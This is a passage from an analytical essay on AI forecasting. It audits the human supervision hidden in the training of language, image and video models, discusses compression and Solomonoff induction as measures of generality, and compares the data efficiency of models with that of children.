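- where the data came from, and how people filtered it
- which alterations of an image the model learns to ignore
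- whether anyone tuned the method on the data that later tests it

The hand check of the 287 papers covered only reliance on pretrained models, and Lao avoids criticising individual methods. We therefore can't tell from this work how much hidden supervision the other five items typically involve.

### A procedure for the audit

Language models need a longer list, because their developers also fine-tune them and train them with reinforcement learning. Many of the relevant choices are visible in the equations that Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, use to describe learning. For self-supervised learning, they are

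(x_in, x_target) = G(x), with x drawn from D

θ* = the parameters θ that minimise the average of L(f_θ(x_in), x_target)

D is the source of the data. G turns each piece of data into a question and an answer, for instance by hiding a word. The model f_θ answers the question, and the loss L scores its answer. People usually choose D, G and L. In reinforcement learning, the system instead tries to maximise its total reward, usually giving less weight to later rewards. People usually write the reward function and build the environment.

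| Where people supply information | What to record |
|---|---|
| Choice and filtering of data | What the developers collected, what they threw away, and how they recognised good data |
| Text and captions | Who wrote them, and which subjects they cover |
| Image augmentations (alterations) | Which differences the model learns to ignore |
| Training objective | What the model has to predict, and whether people had to redesign this for each kind of data |
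| Choice of checkpoint (a saved version of the model) | Which tests decided the version to keep |
| Fine-tuning examples | Who wrote them, or which model did |
| Reward design | Who defined success, and who or what scores each attempt |
| RL environments | Who chose the tasks, tools and rules |

After filling in the table, the auditor should trace information from other models back to its origin. If a language model wrote the fine-tuning examples, the people who supplied that model's training data contributed indirectly. The auditor should also look for ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one ingredient and retrain, to find out which of the listed human choices matter.

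Finally, it helps to ask what makes the human work grow. A rough formula is

H = aN + bK + c

where H is the total human work, N is the number of training examples, K is the number of skills, a is the work per example, b is the work per skill, and c is work that people do only once. Suppose labelling a photograph takes ten seconds. A million photographs then take about 2,800 hours, and ten million take 28,000. This is the growth that worried Irpan before 2020. Self-supervised learning reduces a almost to zero, because people wrote the text and took the pictures for their own reasons. The saving lasts only as long as such material exists, and there is little of it for subjects that people rarely write about or photograph.

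Designing a general unsupervised learner could take a lot of human work (a large c), but each additional skill must take little (a small b), because the learner is supposed to learn almost any subject. The most useful result of an audit is therefore an estimate of b.

### Engineers as part of the learning system

Dupoux and colleagues explain why that work is still considerable. They divide learning into two systems and add a controller. System A learns by observing. At six months, for example, babies can tell apart individual monkeys as well as individual people, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces. System B learns by acting. Babies learning to walk roll, crawl and wobble until something works, rather than starting by copying adults.

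Each system has weaknesses that the other can reduce. System A learns well from large amounts of data, but it can't select what data to collect next and has trouble telling causes from correlations. System B can discover new solutions, but it needs a great many attempts and a well-defined reward. If System A has learned to predict the effects of actions, System B can plan instead of trying everything. System B can also move around and collect more informative data for System A.

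System M, the proposed controller, would determine which system learns, from what, and when. For example, a toddler with a new toy may shake it at random, watch another child, follow a parent's instructions, or pause and imagine what to do with it. System M would monitor simple signals, such as how uncertain a prediction is or whether someone is looking straight at the learner, instead of processing the images and sounds themselves. It would use these signals to select inputs, change what counts as success, or replay a memory.

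In current AI, people do this job. Dupoux and colleagues write that "System M is implemented through humans", meaning scientists, engineers and students. Their main example is the language model. Engineers schedule a huge phase of next-word prediction and then a separate phase of reinforcement learning. They also choose the data, watch the results and change the training procedure.

This is a fair description of how developers work, but it doesn't show that a machine would do the job better or that useful AI has to wait for such a machine. The paper offers a blueprint but no working system. It proposes finding a good System M through a process like evolution, in which each simulated lifetime provides one data point and the search may need millions of lifetimes. The three researchers think fully autonomous learning across a broad range of subjects is "probably decades away". Even then, people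 would define how the evolutionary search measures success and build the environments, so the audit would still find some human supervision.

### Auditing a language model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its data, code and intermediate versions are public, which makes it unusually easy to audit. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. They used hand-written rules and a language detector to remove spam, adult content, badly formed text and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

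A small program then scored the remaining documents for quality. It had been trained with question-and-answer and chat collections as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones, so documents that resembled the good examples got high scores. The final mix used 3.15 billion of the web documents, about one in 80 of the original set.

To choose the proportions of different topics, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them on benchmark tasks, and calculated which mixture should do best. That mixture contained far more science and software than the web does. When the team used tests that emphasised mathematics, coding or general questions, the same procedure produced mixtures that favoured those abilities. The people who chose the tests therefore influenced what the model read, even though nobody wrote labels for it to predict.

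In the next stage, midtraining, developers continue next-word prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection of text. Olmo 3's collection had 100 billion tokens, compared with up to 5.9 trillion in pretraining. More than a quarter of the tokens came from question-and-answer sets, instructions with responses, and worked reasoning, much of it written by other models. For one set, the team took the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and generated 100 similar problems from each. In a trial run, training on the resulting text raised the model's MATH score by 13.2 points. The model was still learning to predict the next word, but its training text now included solutions to problems modelled on the benchmark.

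Midtraining can also determine whether later training works. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the OctoThinker study applied the same reinforcement-learning recipe to two families of models. The recipe greatly improved Qwen's reasoning but failed on Llama, whose midtraining lacked the large amount of worked reasoning that Qwen's had included. An auditor who looked only at the reinforcement learning would credit the reward for gains that the earlier examples had made possible.

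Large models are also developed with these practices. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 550-billion-parameter model, describes generating pretraining questions from the training portions of many public benchmarks, but not the test portions. In an ablation on a related model, adding this data raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, but the average mathematics score hardly changed. NVIDIA then compared a large set of candidate checkpoints and kept one with a good balance of knowledge, mathematics and code.

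Other language models wrote most of the fine-tuning examples that the report describes, including about 370,000 conversations in which a model works through tasks on a computer's command line. People still shaped some of the training data. NVIDIA worked with data vendors to prepare questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer, and its engineers wrote rules to discard software-fixing attempts with bad habits, such as repeatedly editing and testing without making progress. After fine-tuning, the company trained the model with rewards in many environments, and trained more than ten specialised models to act as its teachers.

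For both models, *a* is close to zero in the longest stage of training. Most of the remaining human work is deciding which skills the model should have and preparing material for each.

### RL environments as supervision

An RL environment for a language model contains tasks, the files and tools they require, rules about what the model may do, and a way to compute the reward. To teach a model to repair a certain kind of software, a developer might find a suitable program, introduce a fault, and write tests that pass only when the fault is gone. The model can then make a million attempts without anyone reading them. But the developer has still decided what is worth learning and what counts as success. The developer also has to set the right difficulty, because if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the reward can't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

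*Avalon-M1* (2026) shows the scale of this work. The team trained its model in 147 environments with 2,201,439 tasks, about 15,000 per environment. It built most of the environments itself, relying on its own expertise for subjects such as quantitative finance and machine learning. It also used public environments, and reports that making them learnable "took significant work".

This work counts toward b in the formula. Each environment takes effort from people who know the subject, and then produces feedback almost without limit. That requires much less human effort than labelling for the same amount of feedback, but the total still grows with the number of subjects. The number of environments alone doesn't show the effort involved, because a developer can sometimes generate thousands of tasks automatically from existing software. Better measures would be how many expert hours an environment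 takes and how well the model does at jobs for which nobody has built one. If training in 147 environments prepares a model for most other work, b is already falling, but if every new job needs its own environment, developers will build them for common jobs and leave out people like Patel's editor.

### Auditing an image model

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta that is close to the ideal of learning without labels. Its main training objective uses neither labels nor captions. The paper says that self-supervised learning requires "no human intervention", but it also says that it is unclear how to collect useful data from unlabelled collections.

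The images came from public Instagram posts, so people had taken them and chosen to share them, and the platform had moderated them. The team sorted about 17 billion images into clusters and sampled from each to make a balanced collection of 1,689 million. It added images that resembled those in selected existing datasets, to cover subjects relevant to later tasks, and also added existing datasets directly. In one step out of ten, the model trained only on images from ImageNet-1k, which its collectors had organised into 1,000 categories.

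The team ran an ablation to measure how much this selection helped. They trained a model on each collection for a fifth of the usual number of steps and gave all the models the same tests, which included classifying ImageNet photographs, identifying species in iNaturalist, and finding matching pictures of Paris landmarks.

| Training images | ImageNet (simple classifier) | iNaturalist 2021 | Paris retrieval |
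|---|---|---|---|
| Raw collection | 84.8 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Selected by clustering | 85.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Selected by similarity to existing datasets | 86.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Selection added only 2.4 points on ImageNet but 16.9 on iNaturalist. Clustering alone provided 11.2 of those 16.9 points without requiring anyone to choose model datasets, which suggests that software can take over much of the selection. However, the clustering relied on image descriptions from an earlier model, DINOv2. Although the paper that introduced it, *DINOv2* (2023), has "without Supervision" in its subtitle, the model's developers assembled its training data by retrieving images to extend an initial dataset.

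People also shaped the training objective. The software cuts two large and eight small crops from each photograph and trains the model to represent them consistently. This works well when the crops show parts of the same thing, such as a dog and its ear, and less well when they show unrelated objects.

Siméoni and colleagues relied on labels again to decide how long to train. They kept their settings constant so that they could continue for as long as results on other tasks improved. Classification kept improving, but after about 200,000 steps the model became worse at segmentation, which means marking the area each object covers. They corrected this by training the model to preserve the pattern of similarities between parts of an image that an earlier checkpoint had produced. Checkpoints from 100,000 and 200,000 steps worked about equally well, while one from a million steps made the results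 worse.

The model's loss may not reveal such problems. *EndoDINO* (2025) applied the DINOv2 method to images from endoscopy, and the model scored best on a labelled medical task long after its loss had reached its lowest point. Its developers recommended choosing the checkpoint by its performance on such tasks. Choosing this way takes far fewer labels than supervised training, but a learner that worked without human-made answers would need its own way to tell that it was getting worse.

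DINOv3 therefore depends less on human-made answers than the language models do. It can also do less on its own, since people usually have to train another component on labeled data before it can name or outline an object.

### Are children supervised too?

One objection to this kind of audit is that no person would qualify as an unsupervised learner if every form of supervision counted. Parents name things for children and correct their mistakes, schools set and mark exercises, and evolution has shaped the brain before any lesson starts.

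The objection is right that the target cannot be zero supervision. Lao agrees with a similar argument, that every learning system contains human choices, and says this is a reason to state those choices. Being able to use a teacher may even be part of why people learn so well. Dupoux and colleagues note that many animals learn by watching or copying others, that deliberate guidance is much rarer, and that only people teach abstract rules through language. A test that prevented an AI system from having a teacher would therefore exclude one of the best ways people learn.

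But children make decisions about their own learning that developers mostly make for a model. Babies choose to look at faces and at sequences that are neither too simple nor too complicated. Older children ask for help when they notice that they don't understand, and they trust some teachers more than others.

Developers can also try many ways of training a model and keep the best, which parents can't do with a child. The Olmo 3 team ran 80 trials just to choose its mathematics data for midtraining. Evolution did something comparable over many generations, but it doesn't start again whenever a child takes up a new subject. In the formula, evolution and the design of a model's architecture belong to c, and lessons in a new subject belong to b. A fair comparison would count the work engineers do to prepare a model for each new subject, but it wouldn't compare everything that went into the model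 with a child's lessons alone.

A fair comparison between people and AI systems would use a subject that is new to both, which is difficult because pretraining covers most of what people teach. Dupoux and colleagues suggest counting how many attempts each needs to learn a new video game. To measure supervision as well, the experimenter would have to give both the same instructions, practice material and access to a teacher. Counting corrections would not be enough because, as Rothschild points out, people learn mathematics from explanations of rules as well as from questions and answers. The comparison would also be unfair if developers adjusted the system after finding out what the subject was, or ran it several times and reported only the best result. Earlier experience can't be made equal, so the experimenter would have to report it separately.

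For example, a person and a model might each get the rules of a newly invented card game, an hour with a tutor, and ten practice games before playing strangers. If the model could keep up with the person only after engineers spent a week building a simulator with a reward function, their work would count as teaching.

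## Measuring whether one method learns many kinds of data

Another of the four distances is how far current methods are from a single method that can learn every kind of data. Theorists have defined an ideal learner that can do this and a way to score real systems on any data. The score has weaknesses, so it also helps to look at how much engineers had to change their methods when they moved from text to pictures and video.

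### Solomonoff induction

A computer stores everything as a string of 0s and 1s, so a method that could predict the next digit of any string would work on every kind of data. Ray Solomonoff described such a method, now called Solomonoff induction, in 1964. It combines the predictions of every possible program. Shorter programs start with more weight, and as data come in, weight shifts towards the programs that have predicted well.

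In the version given in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), the probability of a string x is

S(x) = the sum, over all prediction programs q, of 2^(−ℓ(q)) × q(x)

where ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits and q(x) is the probability it gives to the string. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight.

Suppose the string is 010101 and so on. A 5-bit program treats each digit as a coin toss, and a 10-bit program predicts that the digits will alternate. The coin-toss program starts with 32 times as much weight because it is 5 bits shorter. But it gives each new digit a probability of one half, so its weight halves every time, while the alternating program predicts every digit correctly and keeps its full weight. The weights are equal after five digits. After 20, the alternating program has 32,768 times as much weight.

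This method needs remarkably little data. The formula implies that, for every program q,

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The left side is the method's total loss in bits, and the right side is the program's own loss plus its length. If a program of a million bits predicts a video as well as possible, Solomonoff's method loses at most a million bits more than that program, however long the video is.

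However, nobody can run the method exactly, because no computer can work out which programs belong in the sum. Some programs run forever without making a prediction, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. Trying more programs for longer gets closer to the answer, but nobody can calculate how close.

Even this ideal learner has a prior, meaning assumptions it makes before it sees any data. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a language with a built-in command for drawing cats would make pictures of cats look likely from the start. The effect is limited, because a translator of fixed length can let a program written in one language run in another.

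### Why good prediction is good compression

Real systems can still aim for a low total loss on any string, and compression is a practical way to measure how well they do. A model that predicts a file well can also compress it, meaning store it in fewer bits without losing any information.

The standard technique is arithmetic coding. Take the model that assigned "water" a probability of 0.40 and "milk" 0.25 after "The cat drank the". The sender divides a line from 0 to 1, giving "water" the part from 0 to 0.40, "milk" the part from 0.40 to 0.65, and other words the rest. To send "milk", the sender keeps only its part of the line and divides that in the same way for the next word. After the last word, the sender transmits a short binary number that falls within the remaining part. The receiver uses the same model to make the same divisions and read off the words.

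A likely word leaves a wide stretch of the line, which can be specified with few digits. A word with probability p adds −log₂ p bits to the file, so "milk" adds 2 bits. This is the next-word loss converted to bits (1.39 divided by 0.693). The compressed file is only a bit or two longer than the total loss, so training a language model to predict is the same as training it to compress.

A compression program can also be used to generate text. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, an ordinary compression program, by giving a higher probability to characters that made the compressed file shorter. Gzip continued a passage with gibberish, while a language model continued the same passage in fluent English.

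Some researchers treat compression as a stand-in for intelligence, because a program has to find patterns in data to shrink it, and finding patterns is arguably a large part of intelligence. Irpan cited this argument in 2020 from the website of the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress human knowledge. Compression is useful as a measure of generality because it needs no labels and uses the same unit for a novel, a photograph and a song.

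### Counting the size of the model

A fair score has to include the model's size, because the receiver can't decode the file without the model. Otherwise one could cheat by hiding the whole file in the model. Including the size completely changes the result for large models.

Suppose a model averages a loss of 1 bit per byte on a 1 GB file. It can compress the file to 1 billion bits, or 125 MB. But if the model has 70 billion parameters and each takes 2 bytes, its weights take up 140 GB. A sender who also had to transmit the weights would send about 140 times as much data as the original file contains.

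Prequential coding avoids this problem by coding the data while learning it. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training program. The sender encodes the first small piece of the file, which takes many bits because the network is still untrained. After the receiver decodes the piece, both sides train on it in the same way, so their networks remain identical. They repeat this for each remaining piece. The weights never have to be sent, so the total code length is the sum of the losses plus the size of the training program, which is small.

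This score also rewards fast learning. Suppose a network averages 4 bits per byte over the first 100 MB and 1 bit per byte over the other 900 MB. It compresses the file to 50 + 112.5 = 162.5 MB. A network that took 500 MB to reach the same level would compress it to 250 + 62.5 = 312.5 MB, even though it ended up just as good. Since the training program is short, developers also can't hide much knowledge in it.

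The drawback is that the compressor and the decompressor must each do all the training, which takes a lot of computation. Fabrice Bellard's compressor works this way, and in 2024 it held first place on a well-known benchmark for compressing large amounts of text.

### A text model that compressed images and speech

Delétang and colleagues used pretrained models, including Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained on web text, books and code. They prepared 1 GB each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale pieces of ImageNet photographs, and recorded speech, and cut everything into sequences of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla accepts only text, so they turned each byte into a character. They compared Chinchilla with the general-purpose compressors gzip and LZMA2, with PNG for images and FLAC for audio, and with a small transformer they trained on Wikipedia.

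The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better. The ordinary compressors could use the whole file at once.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Images, counting model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 70.7 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 57.9 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 58.5 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 61.9 |
| Small transformer (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 216.5 |
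| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,048.0 |

(The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla's results as 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, which doesn't match its own table. Chinchilla comes first either way.)

Chinchilla, a model trained on text, compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, formats designed for images and audio, if the model's own size isn't counted. It did this through in-context learning, and its predictions improved as it processed more of each sequence. A small transformer more than doubled the size of the images and the speech, so the transformer design alone can't explain Chinchilla's success.

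Chinchilla could have beaten PNG without understanding images. PNG is a simple program, and a model can beat it by predicting that neighbouring pixels will have similar brightness. When Chinchilla completed the right half of a photograph row by row, the result looked less noisy than gzip's but was still incoherent. Chinchilla also compresses far worse than every ordinary compressor once the model's own size is included.

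Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for models small enough to beat other compressors even when the model's size counts toward the compressed size. They trained transformers from scratch on 165 GB of text, images, audio or a mixture, read as raw bytes, and tested them on 1 GB of each kind from other sources. The largest model took up about 40 MB. The best model for audio compressed it to 49% of its original size, compared with 51% for Bellard's compressor and 54% for FLAC. The models also beat the ordinary compressors on text and images if they had been trained on that kind of data. A model trained on equal parts of all three did almost as well on each as a model trained only on that kind.

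The small models did badly on kinds of data they had not trained on. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues therefore found good evidence that one method can learn several kinds of data, but not that learning one kind helps with another.

Compression also weights every bit equally. Much of the information in a photograph is about the exact shade of each pixel, and a model could save many bits by predicting those shades better without learning to tell a cat from a dog. So we also need to know what models can do after learning from images and video.

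### Irpan's worry about language

In 2020, Irpan thought the most likely flaw in his case for shorter timelines was that unsupervised learning "could be way harder for anything outside of language". Sentences are made of reusable parts, which might make them unusually easy to learn from. In 2015, word2vec had succeeded with words, but unsupervised learning had produced "nothing great for images". By 2020, OpenAI had trained transformers much like its language models on music (MuseNet) and images (Image GPT). These models worked, but not as well as specialised designs. Irpan's fast scenario would require a model to learn things like object tracking and basic physics from images alone.

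One reason images are harder, according to Siméoni and colleagues, is that they are continuous, while text comes in separate units. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word, but a patch of 16 by 16 colour pixels has 256^768 possible values, and most differences between them don't matter. Early researchers tried to imitate language models by training a model to fill in hidden parts of an image or put shuffled patches in order. Later methods moved away from predicting pixels.

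### Images

DINOv3, whose hidden supervision the previous section examined, shows that those methods have improved enough to make "nothing great for images" clearly out of date. Its developers trained it without captions, kept its weights fixed, and added components trained on labelled data for particular tasks. The resulting systems scored 66.1 on COCO, a test of finding objects, and 63.0 on ADE20k, a test of outlining them. Both scores beat those of specialised systems whose developers had fine-tuned the whole model. On whole-image tasks such as classification, DINOv3 was about as good as models trained on captioned images.

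The recipe is quite different from next-word prediction, though. For most of training, Siméoni and colleagues minimised

L = L_DINO + L_iBOT + 0.1 × L_Koleo

L_DINO trains the model to give different crops of one photograph similar representations, which are lists of numbers that summarise them. L_iBOT trains it to predict the representations of hidden patches instead of their pixels. L_Koleo pushes the representations of different images apart. The team later added a fourth term to correct a problem with outlining objects. A language model needs only one term in pretraining, because the next word is a clear target.

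The same team applied the recipe to satellite pictures and reports better results than all earlier approaches. This is useful evidence that the recipe works on more than one kind of image, but it doesn't test the recipe on data other than images.

### Video and robots

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. A million hours is about 114 years of continuous viewing, so the results are about what kinds of data a method can handle, not how little data it needs.

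The software cuts each clip into small blocks and hides some of them. One network, the encoder, turns the visible blocks into representations, and a second network predicts the representations of the hidden blocks. The loss is the distance between the predicted and actual representations. Assran and colleagues chose this over predicting pixels because much of a video is unpredictable. It is useful to predict the path of a thrown ball, for example, without also predicting the position of every leaf behind it.

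This choice means that, unlike with text, the encoder helps produce its own targets, so it could reduce the loss to zero by giving every block the same representation. To prevent this, the targets come from a slowly changing copy of the encoder that training doesn't adjust directly. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the approach as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" self-supervised learning.

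V-JEPA 2 learned a lot about motion. With a small component trained on labelled data added on top, it correctly classified 77.3% of clips in Something-Something v2, a test of recognising hand movements and actions with objects. On a test of predicting what a cook will do one second later, it scored 39.7 for including the right action among its five best guesses. The previous best system, which had 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6. V-JEPA 2 was less accurate when it had to predict further ahead.

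The team then added a network that predicts how a scene will change when a robot arm moves. The team trained it on less than 62 hours of video of an arm that people operated by remote control, along with the arm's recorded positions, but without information about which attempts had succeeded. To act, the system receives a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many possible movements, makes the one that should bring the scene closest to the picture, and plans again.

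The team tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. For comparison, they tested Octo, a model trained to copy robot demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with robot training | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
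| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

With 20 attempts per figure, a success rate of 65% could easily be off by 20 points. Oddly, the system did better at picking up and placing the cup than at just grasping it. For the pick-and-place tasks, it received pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the final goal, and the team tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Even so, most of what the system learned about the physical world came from videos that weren't made for robots. This is fairly close to what Irpan's scenario required, though only for short and simple tasks.

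The team also adapted Cosmos, a video-generation model trained on 20 million hours of video, to control the robot. Cosmos took 4 minutes to plan each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and failed every pick-and-place attempt. But it evaluated only a tenth as many possible movements at each stage of planning, so the comparison is better evidence of which model is more practical than of which had learned more.

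### Generated video

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* that video generators could become for vision what language models became for text. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, gave the company's Veo 3 model a picture and a written instruction, then checked whether the eight-second video it produced contained the solution. To test maze solving, for example, they asked for a video of a red circle sliding along the path to a green one.

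"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" tested Google's Veo 3 on 62 tasks judged by eye and 7 scored systematically, using 18,384 generated videos. Veo 3 could outline objects, sharpen blurred pictures and show which things float, without being trained for those tasks. Specialised programs were still better at some of them, such as edge detection, where the best program scored 0.90 and Veo 3 scored 0.77. Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a 5 by 5 grid, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released about half a year earlier.

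A maze counted toward the 78% if any of its ten videos was right. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model that succeeded on an average of one attempt in seven would reach this score. Someone would also have to pick out the correct video. Results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. In a test of completing symmetrical patterns, the best instruction beat the worst by 40 percentage points on simple shapes and 64 on random patterns. Veo 3 did worse than random guessing on puzzles that required reflecting or rotating an object.

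A language model also rewrites the instructions before they reach Veo 3, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that a separate language model could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the picture alone, so the video model must have contributed something to solving those.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, tested Veo 3 on their own benchmark. The model did well at keeping objects and short movements consistent but poorly at long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. They call such models "not yet reliable" as standalone reasoners. Both studies are from autumn 2025. Veo had improved a lot in half a year, so a forecaster should repeat the tests on current models before relying on the scores.

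### How much of the recipe changed

Wiedemer and colleagues write that the "exact same primitives" that worked for language apply to video. They mean training a large generative model on web-scale data to continue what it is given. This is true at a high level, but a video generator doesn't pick from a list of possible next words as a language model does. Veo 3 also follows written instructions, so it has almost certainly learned from videos paired with text, whereas V-JEPA 2 used no text in pretraining.

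| System | Training data | What it learned to predict | Same recipe as for text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Text | The next token | Yes, with no training on images or sound |
| Small transformers of Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues | Text, images, audio | The next byte | Yes |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 billion images | Representations of crops and hidden patches | No, redesigned |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over a million hours of video | Representations of hidden blocks | No, redesigned |
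| Veo 3 | Web-scale video | How a video continues | In outline, with a different way of generating |

Irpan's worry was partly justified. Unsupervised learning works well outside language, but the systems that learned the most from images and video without text needed new objectives that took researchers years to find. The recipe used for language can also be applied unchanged to images and sound, but the evidence for it here is mostly about how well it compresses data.

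This redesign matters less to a forecast than preparing material for each skill, because people redesign a method once for each kind of data, and there are far fewer kinds of data than skills. The redesign would matter more if useful work often involved unfamiliar kinds of data, such as touch or the signals from a new scientific instrument. Researchers could measure it directly by taking a kind of data for which nobody has designed a method and counting the changes engineers must make before an existing method works on it.

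### Low loss without the rule

All these methods are trained to do well on average, and a model can do that without learning the rule behind the data. Suppose the task is to decide whether a list of 20 yes-or-no answers is all "yes". There are 1,048,576 possible lists, and only one is all "yes". A model that always outputs "no" would be wrong on only one of them without having learned the rule.

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that this problem is fundamental. They contrast two goals:

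statistical learning: minimise the average loss over inputs drawn from some distribution

exact learning: minimise the largest loss on any valid input

Success on problems that resemble the training data does not guarantee that a method has learned the correct rule. György and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which transformers solved new reasoning problems perfectly when the problems resembled the training data, but did no better than chance on problems generated differently. The networks could represent the correct rule, but training had led them to a shortcut. György and colleagues also prove that, even for some very simple rules, common training methods will find a shortcut unless they get an enormous number of examples or somebody tailors the method to the task.

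Solomonoff's predictor would not avoid this immediately, because "always say no" is a very short program and would start with a lot of weight. But a single exception would eliminate that program, whereas an ordinary network might barely change after one surprising example. Solomonoff's predictor also makes mistakes, but the length of the correct program limits its total error.

The argument is strongest for arithmetic, logic and other subjects with exact rules. György and colleagues accept that nobody can demand perfection on every input in image or speech recognition, where only examples define the right answer. People don't meet that standard either, since they make mistakes in long additions. Many of the failures they list come from older models, and they acknowledge that newer ones often fix them. The computer-checked proofs that OpenAI published in October 2026 show that a model can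 now produce long, correct deductions, although a checker that rejects bad proofs doesn't stop the model from writing them.

Besides checking that the loss falls, a forecaster should therefore test cases where the rule and the likely shortcut give different answers, such as longer sums than any in training or scenes in which familiar objects behave in unfamiliar ways. Such tests can find weaknesses that a realistic-looking video can hide, such as Veo 3's failure to rotate objects.

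### One architecture or one learner?

Chinchilla, DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 are separate learners, although all three use transformers and so share a way of arranging calculations. They have different weights and were trained towards different goals, so Chinchilla cannot use anything V-JEPA 2 learned about falling objects. A person who has watched glasses fall, by contrast, can use that knowledge when reading about a falling glass or hearing a crash from the next room.

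Developers can connect such models. Assran and colleagues attached V-JEPA 2 to a language model and trained the combination on 88.5 million images and videos paired with text. It correctly answered 84.0% of the questions on PerceptionTest, which covers memory, physics and other skills, the best result for a model of its size. V-JEPA 2 had itself been trained without language, which was commonly thought necessary for a vision model to work well in such a combination. However, the researchers still used text paired with images and videos to link the two models.

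A better test of a shared learner is whether learning one kind of data reduces how much of another it needs:

saving = 1 − (data needed after training on the first kind) / (data needed from scratch)

If a model needs 100 hours of audio to reach a given level of performance from scratch, but only 60 after learning from video, the saving is 40%. A saving of zero would mean that the model learns audio and video separately, even though it uses one network for both.

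The small transformers of Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues showed no such benefit. For example, adding images to the training data did not improve a model's compression of audio, even though one network could learn both. But training on text alone did prepare Chinchilla to find patterns in images and speech. Chinchilla has about 3,500 times as many parameters as the largest of the small transformers, so learning one kind of data may help with another only in large models. The two experiments also used different training data, though, so we can't be sure that size is the reason. Researchers could test this by training models of increasing size on the same mixture of data and measuring the benefit at each size.

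## Comparing how much data models and children need

A method could learn every kind of data and still be far from the target if it needs too much of each. Researchers usually measure sample efficiency by dividing the amount of data a model trained on by the amount a child receives. The ratio depends heavily on what they count as data and on whether the model and the child end up with the same skills.

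### Counting words

The usual figure for a child is 100 million words by about age 12. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, use it and credit a 2017 study of children's language environments by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues. For the model, take Qwen3, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which reported training them on about 36 trillion tokens. English text has roughly 0.75 words per token, so

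words read by the model = 36 trillion × 0.75 = 27 trillion

ratio = 27 trillion / 100 million = 270,000

The figure for children is uncertain. According to *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023), it rests on an assumption that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. Over twelve years, that is 24 to 84 million words, which gives a ratio between about 320,000 and 1.1 million. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives a higher estimate of about 50 million words by age five, or 10 million a year. The evidence therefore supports the ratio only roughly, as a few hundred thousand.

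The startup Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, which is consistent with this calculation. But the company benefits from a high estimate, since it raised $180 million to build AI that learns from much less data, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Another startup, Core Automation, wants models that need 100 times less data. If it succeeded, the ratio would still be about 2,700.

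The bigger problem is that the ratio compares learners with different skills. Qwen3 covers more than a hundred languages and has read about law, chemistry and programming, so it did not need all 27 trillion words to match a 12-year-old. On the other hand, Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but understands it more deeply, and would not make some of the mistakes that models make. A proper measure of sample efficiency fixes the skill:

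ratio at skill s = (data a model needs to reach s) / (data a person needs to reach s)

The figure of 270,000 would equal this ratio only if the model had just reached the child's level when its training ended.

### Counting bytes and hours

Children also learn by looking. LeCun has argued in talks that a young child takes in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model takes in as text. He assumes that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about one byte per second:

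16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes = 115 trillion bytes

At about 4 bytes per token, Qwen3's training text comes to 144 trillion bytes, which is 1.25 times as much data as the child receives, instead of 270,000 times. If each optic nerve fibre carried ten bytes per second instead of one, the child would receive eight times as much data as Qwen3.

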